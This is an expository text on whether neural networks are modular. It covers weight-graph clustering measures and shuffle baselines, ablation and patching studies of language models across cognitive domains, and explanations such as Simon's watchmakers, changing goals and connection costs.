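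A proponent of principles should concede if two networks met every condition of a principle but differed in the property it is supposed to explain, because of a detail the principle treats as irrelevant. This cannot happen when the conditions provably imply the property. If a bacterium failed to adapt exactly, that would show that one of the conditions did not hold in that cell. Claims about modularity are not backed by such a proof, so it could happen to them. Suppose two networks have the same size, the same accuracy and equally separate groups of weights, but damage to one group makes the first network fail at one task and the second fail at all of them. The separation of the weights cannot by itself explain why the first network can still do the others.

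## How modular the weights of trained networks are

Modularity can help explain a network only if the network is modular. The weights are a natural place to check because reading them doesn't require choosing inputs or tasks. Researchers need a measure of how well the network divides into groups and a baseline for how much division to expect by chance.

### The normalised cut

Researchers treat the network as a graph. Each unit is a node, and each weight is a link whose strength is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. A unit's degree is the total strength of its links. If someone sorts the units into k clusters, the normalised cut, or n-cut, is

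n-cut = sum over clusters of (weight leaving the cluster) / (total degree of its units)

Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a cluster's weight that connects it to other clusters. An n-cut of zero means no connections run between clusters.

Take a layer with inputs a and b, outputs c and d, and these weights:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 4 |

Every unit has a degree of 5. The best split puts a with c and b with d. Each cluster then has a total degree of 10, and only the two weights of 1 cross between them, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4.

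Now suppose that inputs a and b each connect to c with weight 4 and to d with weight 1. Grouping a with c and b with d cuts one link of weight 4 and one of weight 1, for a total of 5. The clusters have total degrees of 13 and 7, so the n-cut is 5/13 + 5/7, or about 1.10. No other split into two clusters does better, because both strong links meet at c.

A real network has far too many possible splits to try them all, so researchers use an approximate method called spectral clustering. It gives each unit a position based on its links and then groups units that are close together.

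### Comparison with shuffled weights

Amer and Maul (2019) point out in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* that some standard clustering algorithms divide a graph into the requested number of groups even if the groups do not reflect its real structure. A few large weights or many zeros can also lower the n-cut by accident, which makes a network look more modular.

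In the shuffle test, researchers randomly rearrange the weights within each layer, run the clustering again, and repeat this many times. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than nearly all the shuffled copies, the arrangement of its weights must be responsible, because the copies have the same weights in each layer.

The test needs many weights to be informative. There are six ways to place two 4s and two 1s in the small layer. Two give 0.4 and the other four give 1.10, so a random shuffle matches the modular arrangement one time in three. In a layer with four inputs and four outputs, only 18 of the 12,870 ways to place eight 4s and eight 1s give 0.4, or one in 715. With many thousands of weights, the test can detect much weaker divisions.

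A trained network can also be less modular than random shuffles of its weights. The average n-cut over the six placements is about 0.87. The layer whose strong links both lead to c has a higher n-cut, so it is less modular than a typical shuffle.

### Small image classifiers

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, applied this test to multilayer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 units. They trained ten networks on each of three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and a shrunken greyscale version of CIFAR-10. During further training, they pruned 90% of the weights. They then divided each network into four clusters and compared it with 320 shuffled copies.

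All ten Fashion-MNIST networks were more modular (had a lower n-cut) than every one of their shuffled versions, as were seven of the ten MNIST networks but only one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less modular than all their shuffled versions. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 42% of new images correctly, compared with 98% for MNIST and 89% for Fashion-MNIST, so they may be weak evidence about networks that do their task well.

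Even the clearest difference was small. In the Fashion-MNIST networks, an average of 47% of a cluster's connection weight went to other clusters, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. With units assigned at random to four equal clusters, the figure would be about 75%. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The result also depends on the number of clusters. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), all ten MNIST networks passed the test when divided into seven or ten clusters, but no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network passed when divided into two.

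One possible reason is that the best two-way split separates the early layers from the late ones. These networks have five sets of weights. If all five had the same total strength, cutting through the middle set would give an n-cut of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. The trained networks and their shuffles all scored slightly over 0.3. Shuffling within layers leaves each layer's total unchanged, so the test could not detect anything special about such a split.

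### Large image networks

Filan and colleagues also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These convolutional networks slide filters across an image, so each node of the graph was a channel, meaning one filter's outputs across the image. They divided each network into 12 clusters and made 100 shuffled copies of each network. In the table, their n-cuts are converted into the average share of a cluster's connection weight that goes to other clusters.

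| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Each network was more modular than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, but the differences are again small. ResNet-50 improves on its shuffles by only half a percentage point. That gap amounts to dozens of standard deviations because the shuffles differed so little from one another, but it gives little reason to expect that someone could understand one part of the network without the rest.

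The low figures for ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 are not good evidence of learned modules either, since their shuffled copies score almost as low. Filan and colleagues think Inception-V3's modular architecture probably explains its low score. Depth alone can also lower the score. If the total weight between neighbouring layers is the same throughout the network, a cluster of four whole successive layers sends only a quarter of its weight outside, however the weights inside the layers are arranged. This may be why the share falls as the ResNets get deeper.

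Other convolutional networks failed the test. Filan and colleagues trained and pruned 40 small ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and none had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles. In a version of VGG-16 that they trained on CIFAR-10 without pruning or regularisation, 68% of a cluster's weight left it, compared with 32% after shuffling. This may be because the strongest links in these networks converge on the same channels, as they did on c in the small layer, while shuffling scatters them into separate tight groups.

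Whether a network passes therefore varies with its architecture and with the pruning and regularisation used in training. To explain a network's behaviour by its modularity, researchers have to measure how modular that network is and report the size of the difference as well as its statistical significance.

### Transformers

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, applied the same measure to the perceptron blocks of DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images, treating each block as a separate graph. Zhang subtracted the trained network's n-cut from the average n-cut of shuffled copies, so a larger gap means more modular weights.

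The gap was 0.27 before pruning, 0.54 after Zhang removed 70% of the weights, and 1.03 after 90%. Much of the increase came from which weights were removed. When Zhang left the zeros in place and shuffled only the remaining weights, the gap at 70% was 0.33, not much above the original 0.27.

The connections between blocks need a different method. Transformers also contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text or image. Heads and neurons add their outputs to a shared list of numbers at each position, called the residual stream. Later components take their input from this stream, so no single weight links one head to another.

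Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, estimates these links from the weights of seven language models. If W is the matrix with which one component writes to the stream and R is the matrix with which another reads from it, the strength of the link is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two neurons, C is 1 if one reads along exactly the direction in which the other writes, and 0 if the directions are perpendicular. If the directions are random, C² averages 1/d, where d is the length of the stream. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of an early language model from OpenAI, d is 768.

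Training changed most of the links between heads. In untrained models, only 2–3% of pairs were more than two standard deviations above chance, and a similar share were that far below it. In the trained models, 70–89% of pairs were that far above or below chance. Some heads read much more of another head's output than random heads would, and others read much less.

This shows that the weights are highly organised, but not that they divide into groups. To look for groups, Wang compared each of the 28,512 possible links between GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads with others of the same type and distance, and kept the 1,051 strongest. The Louvain algorithm then sorted the heads into five communities. The division was stable over ten runs, and every community spanned at least eight of the model's 12 layers.

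The Louvain algorithm looks for the division of a network into clusters with the highest modularity score, Q. Q is the share of total link weight that falls inside clusters, minus the share expected if links were random but each node kept its degree. In the small layer with an n-cut of 0.4, 80% of the weight lies inside the clusters, compared with an expected 50%, so Q is 0.3.

The algorithm searches for the best division, so it can find a positive Q even in a random graph. Finding five stable communities therefore does not show how separate they are. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) also warns that the algorithm has limitations when applied to neural networks, which differ from the graphs researchers usually use it on.

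There is better evidence that the model relies on one of the communities. It contained all five heads known to continue repeated text, and ablating it removed most of that ability. But Wang's map shows which connections the weights allow, not how much the model uses them on real text.

### Why groups of weights need not be functional groups

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* includes an early test of whether clusters in the weights do anything in particular. The researchers divided a network trained on Fashion-MNIST into ten clusters and disabled the part of each cluster in a single layer. For comparison, they disabled 100 random sets of the same number of units from that layer. Disabling some parts reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than disabling any of the random sets did, but many parts were very small or made little difference.

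This shows that some clusters are important, but not that they have separate functions, because a cluster could matter equally for every kind of clothing. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) therefore also measured how consistently the neurons in a cluster respond to the same features of the input. They found some clusters that were both important and consistent.

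Zhang found that pruning can make a network's weights much more modular without making its decisions about different classes depend on fewer or more separate components. For each of 100 classes, such as the American alligator, Zhang looked for a small set of components that could reproduce the network's decisions about that class. These sets averaged 15.0% of the components before pruning and between 15.6% and 15.9% afterwards. Relative to their size, the sets also overlapped at least as much as before.

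One reason for such a mismatch is that weak links add up over several layers. Suppose a network stacks copies of the small layer with an n-cut of 0.4, and its units only sum their inputs. One fifth of the weight crosses between the two clusters at every layer. After one layer, 80% of an output's total weight comes from the input in its own cluster. This falls to 68% after two layers and 56% after four, close to the 50% that would mean no separation.

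*Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) states that structural modularity leads to functional modularity only if paths of several steps also stay within modules. This may help explain why the modules in small two-module networks specialised reliably only when very few connections linked them.

There is also more than one way to define a unit's function, such as by what activates it or by how it affects the output. Units that are similar by one definition can differ by the other. For example, two units in a digit classifier might both respond to a loop at the top of the image, but one affects the score for 9 and the other the score for 8. Two other units might respond to different ways of writing a 4 but both raise the score for 4.

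Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, examined how much this matters in 249 small networks trained on MNIST. They measured the similarity of units within a layer in eight ways. Four were upstream measures, which compare how units respond to inputs, such as whether two units are active for the same images. The other four were downstream measures, which compare how units affect the outputs or the loss. For each measure, they found the clusters with the highest Q.

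The upstream measures largely agreed with one another about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures. But upstream and downstream clusters agreed little with each other, even in the same layer of the same network. Lange and colleagues had expected all eight measures to give similar results. The disagreement was slightly greater in untrained networks, so training did not create it.

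These networks were small, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that recognising digits may not have a meaningful modular solution. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who interprets clusters of weights as functional modules. The n-cut combines a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so its clusters may match neither what the units respond to nor what they affect. Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raised Q by making units behave almost identically, which is closer to redundancy than to a division of labour.

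The opposite mistake is possible too, because a network can keep two functions separate without having separate groups of units. For example, a layer that passes each of two inputs to its own hidden unit, with weights of 1 and no cross-connections, has an n-cut of 0. Rotating the hidden activity by 45 degrees replaces these two weights with four of magnitude about 0.71 and raises the n-cut to 1. If the units are linear and the next layer reverses the rotation, the outputs do not change.

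Such a rotation changes what a network with ordinary nonlinear units computes, but a trained network may still represent separate functions along directions that each involve many units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) therefore looks for a rotation that reveals independent subspaces, each a set of such directions. It then uses ablation to test whether removing a subspace impairs one function and how much it damages the others.

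## How modular large language models are in function

Researchers can test functional modularity directly by finding the components that one task relies on and checking whether other tasks need them too. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this with individual weights. They froze a trained network and trained a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and removes the rest. A penalty pushed the mask to drop every weight that a chosen subtask did not need. They then inverted the mask, which removed the weights it had kept, to see whether other subtasks could do without them. If a network reuses a module whenever the same subtask recurs, the masks for each occurrence should select the same weights. They reported that common networks failed to reuse modules in this way.

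In 2022 Dobs and colleagues asked why the brain handles faces and objects separately. According to *A tale of two lexica*, a later paper on how networks represent words, they trained one network on faces and another with the same architecture on objects, and each did worse on the other's task. When they trained a single network on both, it split into two subnetworks, one for faces and one for objects. Some of this specialisation may exist before training, since *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes selectivity for faces in networks with random weights.

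### Estimating what each neuron contributes

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. To find the neurons that matter for a task, they used pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers.

Activation patching could measure how much each neuron affects a model's choice between 101, the answer to "86 + 15 =", and 102, the answer to "86 + 16 =". A researcher would run the first prompt, replace one neuron's activity with its activity on the second prompt, and see how far M falls, where M is the model's score for 101 minus its score for 102. This needs a separate run for every neuron, and even the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million neurons in its perceptron layers.

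Attribution patching estimates all these effects together:

1. Run both prompts and record each neuron's activity, z on the first and z′ on the second.
2. Work backwards through the network once to find each neuron's slope, meaning how much M changes per unit of extra activity.
3. Give each neuron the score (z − z′) × slope.
4. Add up the scores over all the pairs in the task and rank the neurons.

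Suppose a neuron's activity is 2 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, and its slope is 0.4. Its score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, so changing its activity from 2 to 0.5 should lower M by about 0.6. A neuron that responds differently to the two prompts but doesn't influence the answer has a slope of zero, so its score is also zero.

The estimate is exact only if M changes in a straight line. Suppose M rises one for one with a neuron's activity until the activity reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the activity is 3 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, replacing the 3 with 0 lowers M by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the neuron scores zero. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used a version that averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. In this example the slope is 1 for a third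 of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the score is 3 × 1/3, the correct value of 1. They caution that even this version is better at ranking components than at estimating the size of their effects.

### Four domains and 46 tasks

Han and colleagues chose 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. The language tasks include making verbs agree with their subjects. The formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and computer code. A physical reasoning task asks whether a surface absorbs or reflects light, with rough charcoal in one prompt and a shiny steel blade in the other. A social reasoning task asks how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs of prompts where it answered both correctly, and left out any task where it did so for fewer than 60% of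 the pairs.

For each task, the researchers took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When they randomly reassigned the tasks to domains 10,000 times, gaps this large practically never appeared. All six models showed more overlap within domains than between them.

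Both percentages are low. If each task has 1,000 neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 229 of them, so more than three quarters of each set differs. An overlap of 3.0% means that two tasks in different domains share about 58. Two random sets of this size, drawn from a million neurons, would share only one on average. Tasks in different domains therefore share many more neurons than chance would produce, though far fewer than tasks in the same domain.

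Neurons for the different domains also mostly lie in the same middle and late layers rather than in separate parts of the model, although many language neurons are in the early layers too.

### What happens when researchers interfere

Attribution patching only estimates effects, so Han and colleagues also changed the neurons' activity directly. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a second task, and replaced those neurons' activity with what the second task's alternative prompt would have produced. If the neurons matter for the second task, this should push the model towards the wrong answer. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not.

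The domains differed a good deal. In the table, "other domains" refers to the effect of a domain's neurons on tasks outside it.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
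| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language is the most separate domain. The evidence for a social module is weaker because the difference in accuracy losses was not statistically significant for the social domain.

Formal reasoning also dominates the average loss of 25.9 points within domains, because its 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to about 19 points. Some overlap within a domain may also come from tasks that are nearly the same. Eight of the formal reasoning tasks are sums in symbols or the same kinds of sum in words, and three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these".

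The size of the losses also depends on the kind of interference. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also replaced each neuron's activity with its average or with zero. For formal reasoning, the loss within the domain fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 with the average and 6.2 with zero. For physical reasoning, it fell from 14.9 to 1.8 and 3.7. Scores still fell more on tasks in the same domain than on others. But the larger figures come from feeding the model misleading information, so they overstate how much of an ability is lost when the neurons stop contributing.

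The number of neurons also matters. The next table gives the overlaps for all six models and the accuracy losses for Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains weighted equally.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
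| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Han and colleagues point out that larger sets tend to overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so chance does not explain most of the 10.2% overlap. The neurons that matter most for a task are fairly specific to its domain, while the many that matter less are shared much more widely.

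### Whether the wording produces the pattern

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Social tasks include words for people and feelings, and physical tasks include words for objects and materials. The overlap might reflect this shared vocabulary rather than shared reasoning.

Han and colleagues first checked this with GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. It got both prompts right for 77% of the language pairs, but for only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other domains, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio was 1.6. GPT-2 can represent the meanings of words about people and objects, so the vocabulary alone did not produce the full pattern.

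The comparison with GPT-2 is of limited use. GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts, so attribution patching, which looks for neurons that make the answer change, had little to find. GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training. Because GPT-2 is a trained network, the comparison doesn't measure how much overlap exists before training.

As a more direct check, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts themselves in four ways and used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups. The best of these measures used a sentence encoder, a network trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. It scored 0.39 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the four domains and 0 means chance, while neuron overlap scored 0.78.

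They then controlled for prompt similarity. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons, but the size of the effect depended on the similarity measure. With the three simpler measures, which work from individual words, being in the same domain raised overlap by 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations. With the sentence encoder, it raised overlap by only 0.14, so the domain matters beyond the wording, but perhaps not by much.

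Similar formats could also contribute. Seven of the nine physical tasks give the model two labelled examples and a third to label. Neurons that match a new case to an example could help in all seven, even if they have nothing to do with physics. Three of the social tasks use the same format. If the format matters, those three should share more neurons with the physical tasks than the other social tasks do, which would be easy to check.

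### Other ways of looking for modules

Hanna and colleagues tested a broader division, between formal linguistic competence and functional competence, which Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) drew in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, as in grammar, and functional competence is using language to do things such as reason or recall facts. Hanna and colleagues chose five main tasks for each kind of competence and five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced all activity outside it with activity from an altered prompt.

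The circuits contained, on average, between 0.7% and 3% of the model's connections and overlapped little. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks, and 0.11 for mixed pairs. These low overlaps are poor evidence for a single language module. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are almost the same task.

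They also ran each circuit on the other tasks. To measure how well a circuit did, they calculated

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

where m is the whole model's performance, m_C is the performance with only the circuit intact, and m_0 is the performance when all activity comes from the altered prompt. F is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 if it adds nothing. The median was 0.11 when a formal circuit ran another formal task and 0.14 when a functional circuit ran another functional task. It was 0.01 and 0.05 for the two mixed combinations. Formal circuits are therefore more useful for other formal tasks, but they typically recover only about a tenth of the performance.

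These results can be partly reconciled with those of Han and colleagues. "Functional" tasks include several kinds of reasoning that Han and colleagues treat as separate domains, so we would not expect them all to share a circuit. Hanna and colleagues did find an average overlap of 0.27 among three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects. They also had to include enough of the model to do each task, whereas Han and colleagues counted only the most important neurons. Han and colleagues' figures show the separation shrinking as they counted more neurons. The low overlap among formal tasks is harder to reconcile with a single language module, although Hanna and colleagues chose more varied formal tasks, with fewer near-duplicates.

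In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and ranked units by how consistently they responded more strongly to the sentences. They then set the top 1% of units to zero in ten models, and performance on language tests fell sharply in all ten. Given "The quick brown fox", one model normally continued "jumps over the lazy dog", but with these units set to zero it mostly repeated the word "fool". Removing the same number of random units left the sentence intact.

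The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three models and for social inference in four. Han and colleagues may have found a more consistent pattern because their method selects neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. A neuron can respond to a kind of input without affecting what the model does with it.

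Hanna and colleagues doubt even the language result. Setting activity to zero can put a model in a state it never encounters in normal use, and some neurons have activity up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. They suggest that AlKhamissi and colleagues may have selected these high-activity neurons and broken the model by removing them. The selection method makes this less likely. It used a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by a measure of its variability, so multiplying all of a neuron's activity by 20 would not change its score. The objection still has some force, because a neuron with large activity that hardly varies could score highly from a small difference between the averages.

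The methods described so far start with tasks or contrasts that people have chosen. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead use an algorithm to sort neurons and text samples into modules together, without grouping the tasks in advance. They apply it to three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The algorithm looks for modules of similar size whose neurons are active on the samples in the same module. But it must put each neuron in exactly one module, and the researchers choose the number of modules, from 5 to 20. It would return separate modules even if every neuron served several functions, so the result does not show that the functions are separate in the model. A neuron's strong activity on some samples also does not show that the neuron is necessary for processing them.

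### Neurons that every task needs

A model can have specialised neurons and still depend on shared ones for everything. Hanna and colleagues found that every perceptron layer appeared in every circuit they compared. Most of the shared connections ran between perceptron layers, throughout the model. Excluding the shared connections from the comparison cut the circuits to half their size or less.

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found more dramatic evidence that different abilities share neurons. The researchers gave models one prompt each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual questions, and looked for neurons that were among the most active on all four. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 90 of these, or 0.0072% of its neurons, counting parts of the attention heads as neurons. Setting their activity to zero reduced accuracy to zero on tests of all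 four abilities. Replacing their activity with its average also made the model fail completely. Removing 90 random neurons made little difference.

One of the four tests is multiple choice, so a model that had lost its knowledge but could still guess should have scored above zero on it. The model had probably stopped producing usable answers. It cannot do any of the tasks without these neurons, but they may be closer to a basic requirement for producing answers than to a general reasoning module.

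Han and colleagues' method would tend to miss such neurons. If a neuron is equally active for "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", z − z′ and its score are both zero, however much the model's output depends on it. The method finds neurons that help the model produce one answer rather than the other. This is a good way to avoid counting general-purpose neurons as part of arithmetic, but it leaves out much of what the tasks share.

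It also leaves out much of the network. Han and colleagues scored only the neurons in the perceptron layers at the last position in the prompt, just before the answer. They did not score the attention heads that bring information to that position, or the neurons that process earlier words. The results could therefore be right about the last stage of each task even if the earlier stages are mostly shared.

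### From six models to a general principle

Han and colleagues suggest that modularity "may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems". They compare brains and language models to bats and whales, which evolved echolocation separately. This is the same argument from independent origins that Cao and Yamins make about fins.

Their argument against one rival explanation is fairly strong. Some neuroscientists think the brain has specialised areas because keeping most neurons inactive during any one task saves energy. Training does not penalise these models for active neurons. If the models are modular anyway, modularity does not require pressure to save energy. One good example is enough to support that conclusion, but the claim about intelligent systems in general needs more evidence.

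The six models come from four families, but they are not independent examples because all are transformers that learnt from human text. The people who wrote that text have these networks in their brains, and they often write about arithmetic and about other people's feelings in different places. A model could divide its neurons along the same lines because the data are divided that way. Stronger evidence would come from systems that learn to reason about numbers, objects and other agents without human text.

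The match with the brain is also partly indirect. Han and colleagues assigned the tasks to domains according to what neuroscientists know about each brain network, but they acknowledge that many of the tasks have no direct test in people. The clustering algorithm recovered most of the four domains without using the labels, but the researchers had chosen tasks from four domains and set the algorithm to find four groups. The result shows that these categories fit the models' neurons well, though another set of tasks might reveal divisions that cut across them.

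### Locating neurons without finding an algorithm

The evidence for this general principle comes from tools that mechanists developed. Han and colleagues could not have found these groups from the models' behaviour alone, so they measured individual neurons and intervened on them. Yet they did not trace how the neurons work together to perform any of the 46 tasks. Knowing which neurons matter for addition in a large model is not enough to determine whether it adds with sines and cosines, as the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied does.

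Even so, the list allows some predictions. Disrupting the neurons that matter for one arithmetic task should impair other formal reasoning tasks much more than grammar. We can predict this without knowing how the model does arithmetic. A mechanist can reply that we still need to know which neurons to disrupt, and that the prediction gives only a rough idea of how much accuracy will fall. It also gives no idea of which wrong answers the model will produce.

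The experiments show that accuracy depends on particular neurons, but not that anything depends on the model being modular. To show that, researchers would have to make a model more or less modular and see what else changes. Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *CORTEX*, describe a way to do this during training. Their method divides the weights into small groups and measures how each domain of data would change them. It puts a group mainly into a shared module if several domains would change it in similar ways, or mainly into one domain's module if that domain would change it most. Researchers could train two models of the same size on the same data, only one with this method, and then train both on a new domain. If modularity protects what a model has already learned, the more modular model should lose less of it.

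## Whether training pressures account for modularity

CORTEX is designed to make networks modular. Han and colleagues' six language models were not trained that way, so something else must have divided their neurons. A principle explains the division only if changing the supposed cause changes the result. Researchers have tested several possible causes by adding them to small networks or removing them. If adding a pressure increases modularity, that pressure can produce modularity, but it may be unrelated to the modularity of ordinary networks, whose training may not include it.

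### Simon's watchmakers

The best-known argument that modularity is a general principle comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who compared two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. *simons watchmakers and the future of courseware* (2016) quotes his calculation. Both men make watches of 1,000 parts and have to stop work whenever the telephone rings. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, which falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch.

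Suppose each watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted while adding each part. Tempus finishes a watch he has started with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Hora finishes a subassembly with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90, and if she is interrupted, she loses only her work on that subassembly.

If a watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted at each part, completing n parts in a row takes (0.99^−n − 1)/0.01 parts on average, counting the wasted ones. Tempus has to complete all 1,000 parts of a watch in a row, which takes about 2.3 million. Hora builds in assemblies of 10, which take about 10.6 parts each. Each of her watches needs 111 assemblies, so she adds about 1,170 parts and works about 2,000 times as fast as Tempus. Simon's figure was 4,000. Course questions from MIT credit Nancy Lynch with noticing that his calculation was wrong, though only by a factor of two.

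The argument applies only when work builds up part by part, interruptions destroy whatever is unfinished, and finished pieces survive. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, adjusts all the weights together rather than finishing some parts before starting others. Engineers can also resume interrupted training from the last saved weights. A network without modules therefore doesn't have to be started over after each interruption, as Tempus's work did.

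In Herbert Simon's parable of the watchmakers, a telephone call makes a watchmaker lose unfinished work, and building from stable subassemblies limits the loss. The nearest counterpart in training is a step that improves one ability and damages another. A network that learns French and then trains only on arithmetic may lose much of its ability in French, and separate components would limit the damage. But ordinary training mixes its examples, so French examples soon recur. Simon's argument should apply better when the task keeps changing.

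### Goals that change

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon used simulated evolution to study changing tasks. In each generation, a program copies the most successful networks with random alterations. In one task, a network receives eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and certain patterns on each side count as objects. For a while the network has to output whether both sides contain an object, then whether either side does, and later the goal switches back.

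A network with a separate detector for each side can easily switch from detecting objects on both sides to detecting an object on either side. Suppose each detector outputs 1 for an object and 0 otherwise, and a final unit adds the two outputs. The switch then only requires lowering the final unit's threshold from 1.5 to 0.5, whereas a network that mixes all eight pixels from the start may need many changes.

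According to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review of this research, networks evolved faster and became modular when goals varied in this way, but did not become modular when goals stayed constant. Randomly varying goals did not produce modularity either, so change alone was not the cause. Modularity decreased when the goals stopped varying. These results are good evidence that the networks would not have become modular without this kind of variation. Kashtan and Alon suggest that the changing goals lead the population to a region where good solutions to all the goals lie close together.

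There is much less evidence from gradient descent, and it is mostly informal. One small trial trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits, x and y, shown side by side. Some networks always had to output x + y, while others had to output ax + by, with a and b changing during training. When the experimenter replaced one digit, the activations changed by about 0.68 of their typical size in the first group and 0.55 in the second. Varying the goal apparently made the processing of the two digits somewhat more independent, but there were only about four successful runs of each kind, and the experimenter was not satisfied with the measure.

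Evolution and gradient descent also change connections differently. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, mutations that multiplied connection strengths by random numbers led to modular structure under modular goals, but mutations that added random numbers did not. Multiplication tends to keep weak connections weak. For example, doubling a connection of strength 0.01 raises it only to 0.02, while adding 0.1 raises it to 0.11.

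The study of mutations doesn't settle what gradient descent would do. Gradient descent adds an amount to each weight, as the second kind of mutation does, but the amount isn't random, and in a network with several layers the effect can resemble multiplication. In the chain of two weights that Saxe and colleagues analysed, each weight changes in proportion to the other, so a path with two tiny weights strengthens very slowly.

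### The cost of connections

Biologists have proposed other pressures. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) lists interference between patterns of activity, noise in the process that turns genes into a network, and the resources needed to build and maintain connections.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested the last of these. They used the eight-pixel task but kept the goal fixed, so their networks always had to report whether both sides contained an object. Selection favoured accuracy alone in one version of the experiment, and in the other it also favoured short connections, penalising each connection by the square of its length. They ran each version 50 times for 25,000 generations. The table gives medians, except in the second row. Q is the modularity score from the earlier discussion of weights. It compares the number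 of connections inside clusters with the number expected by chance.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt when the goal changed from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |

The last row comes from a follow-up with networks that had already reached perfect accuracy.

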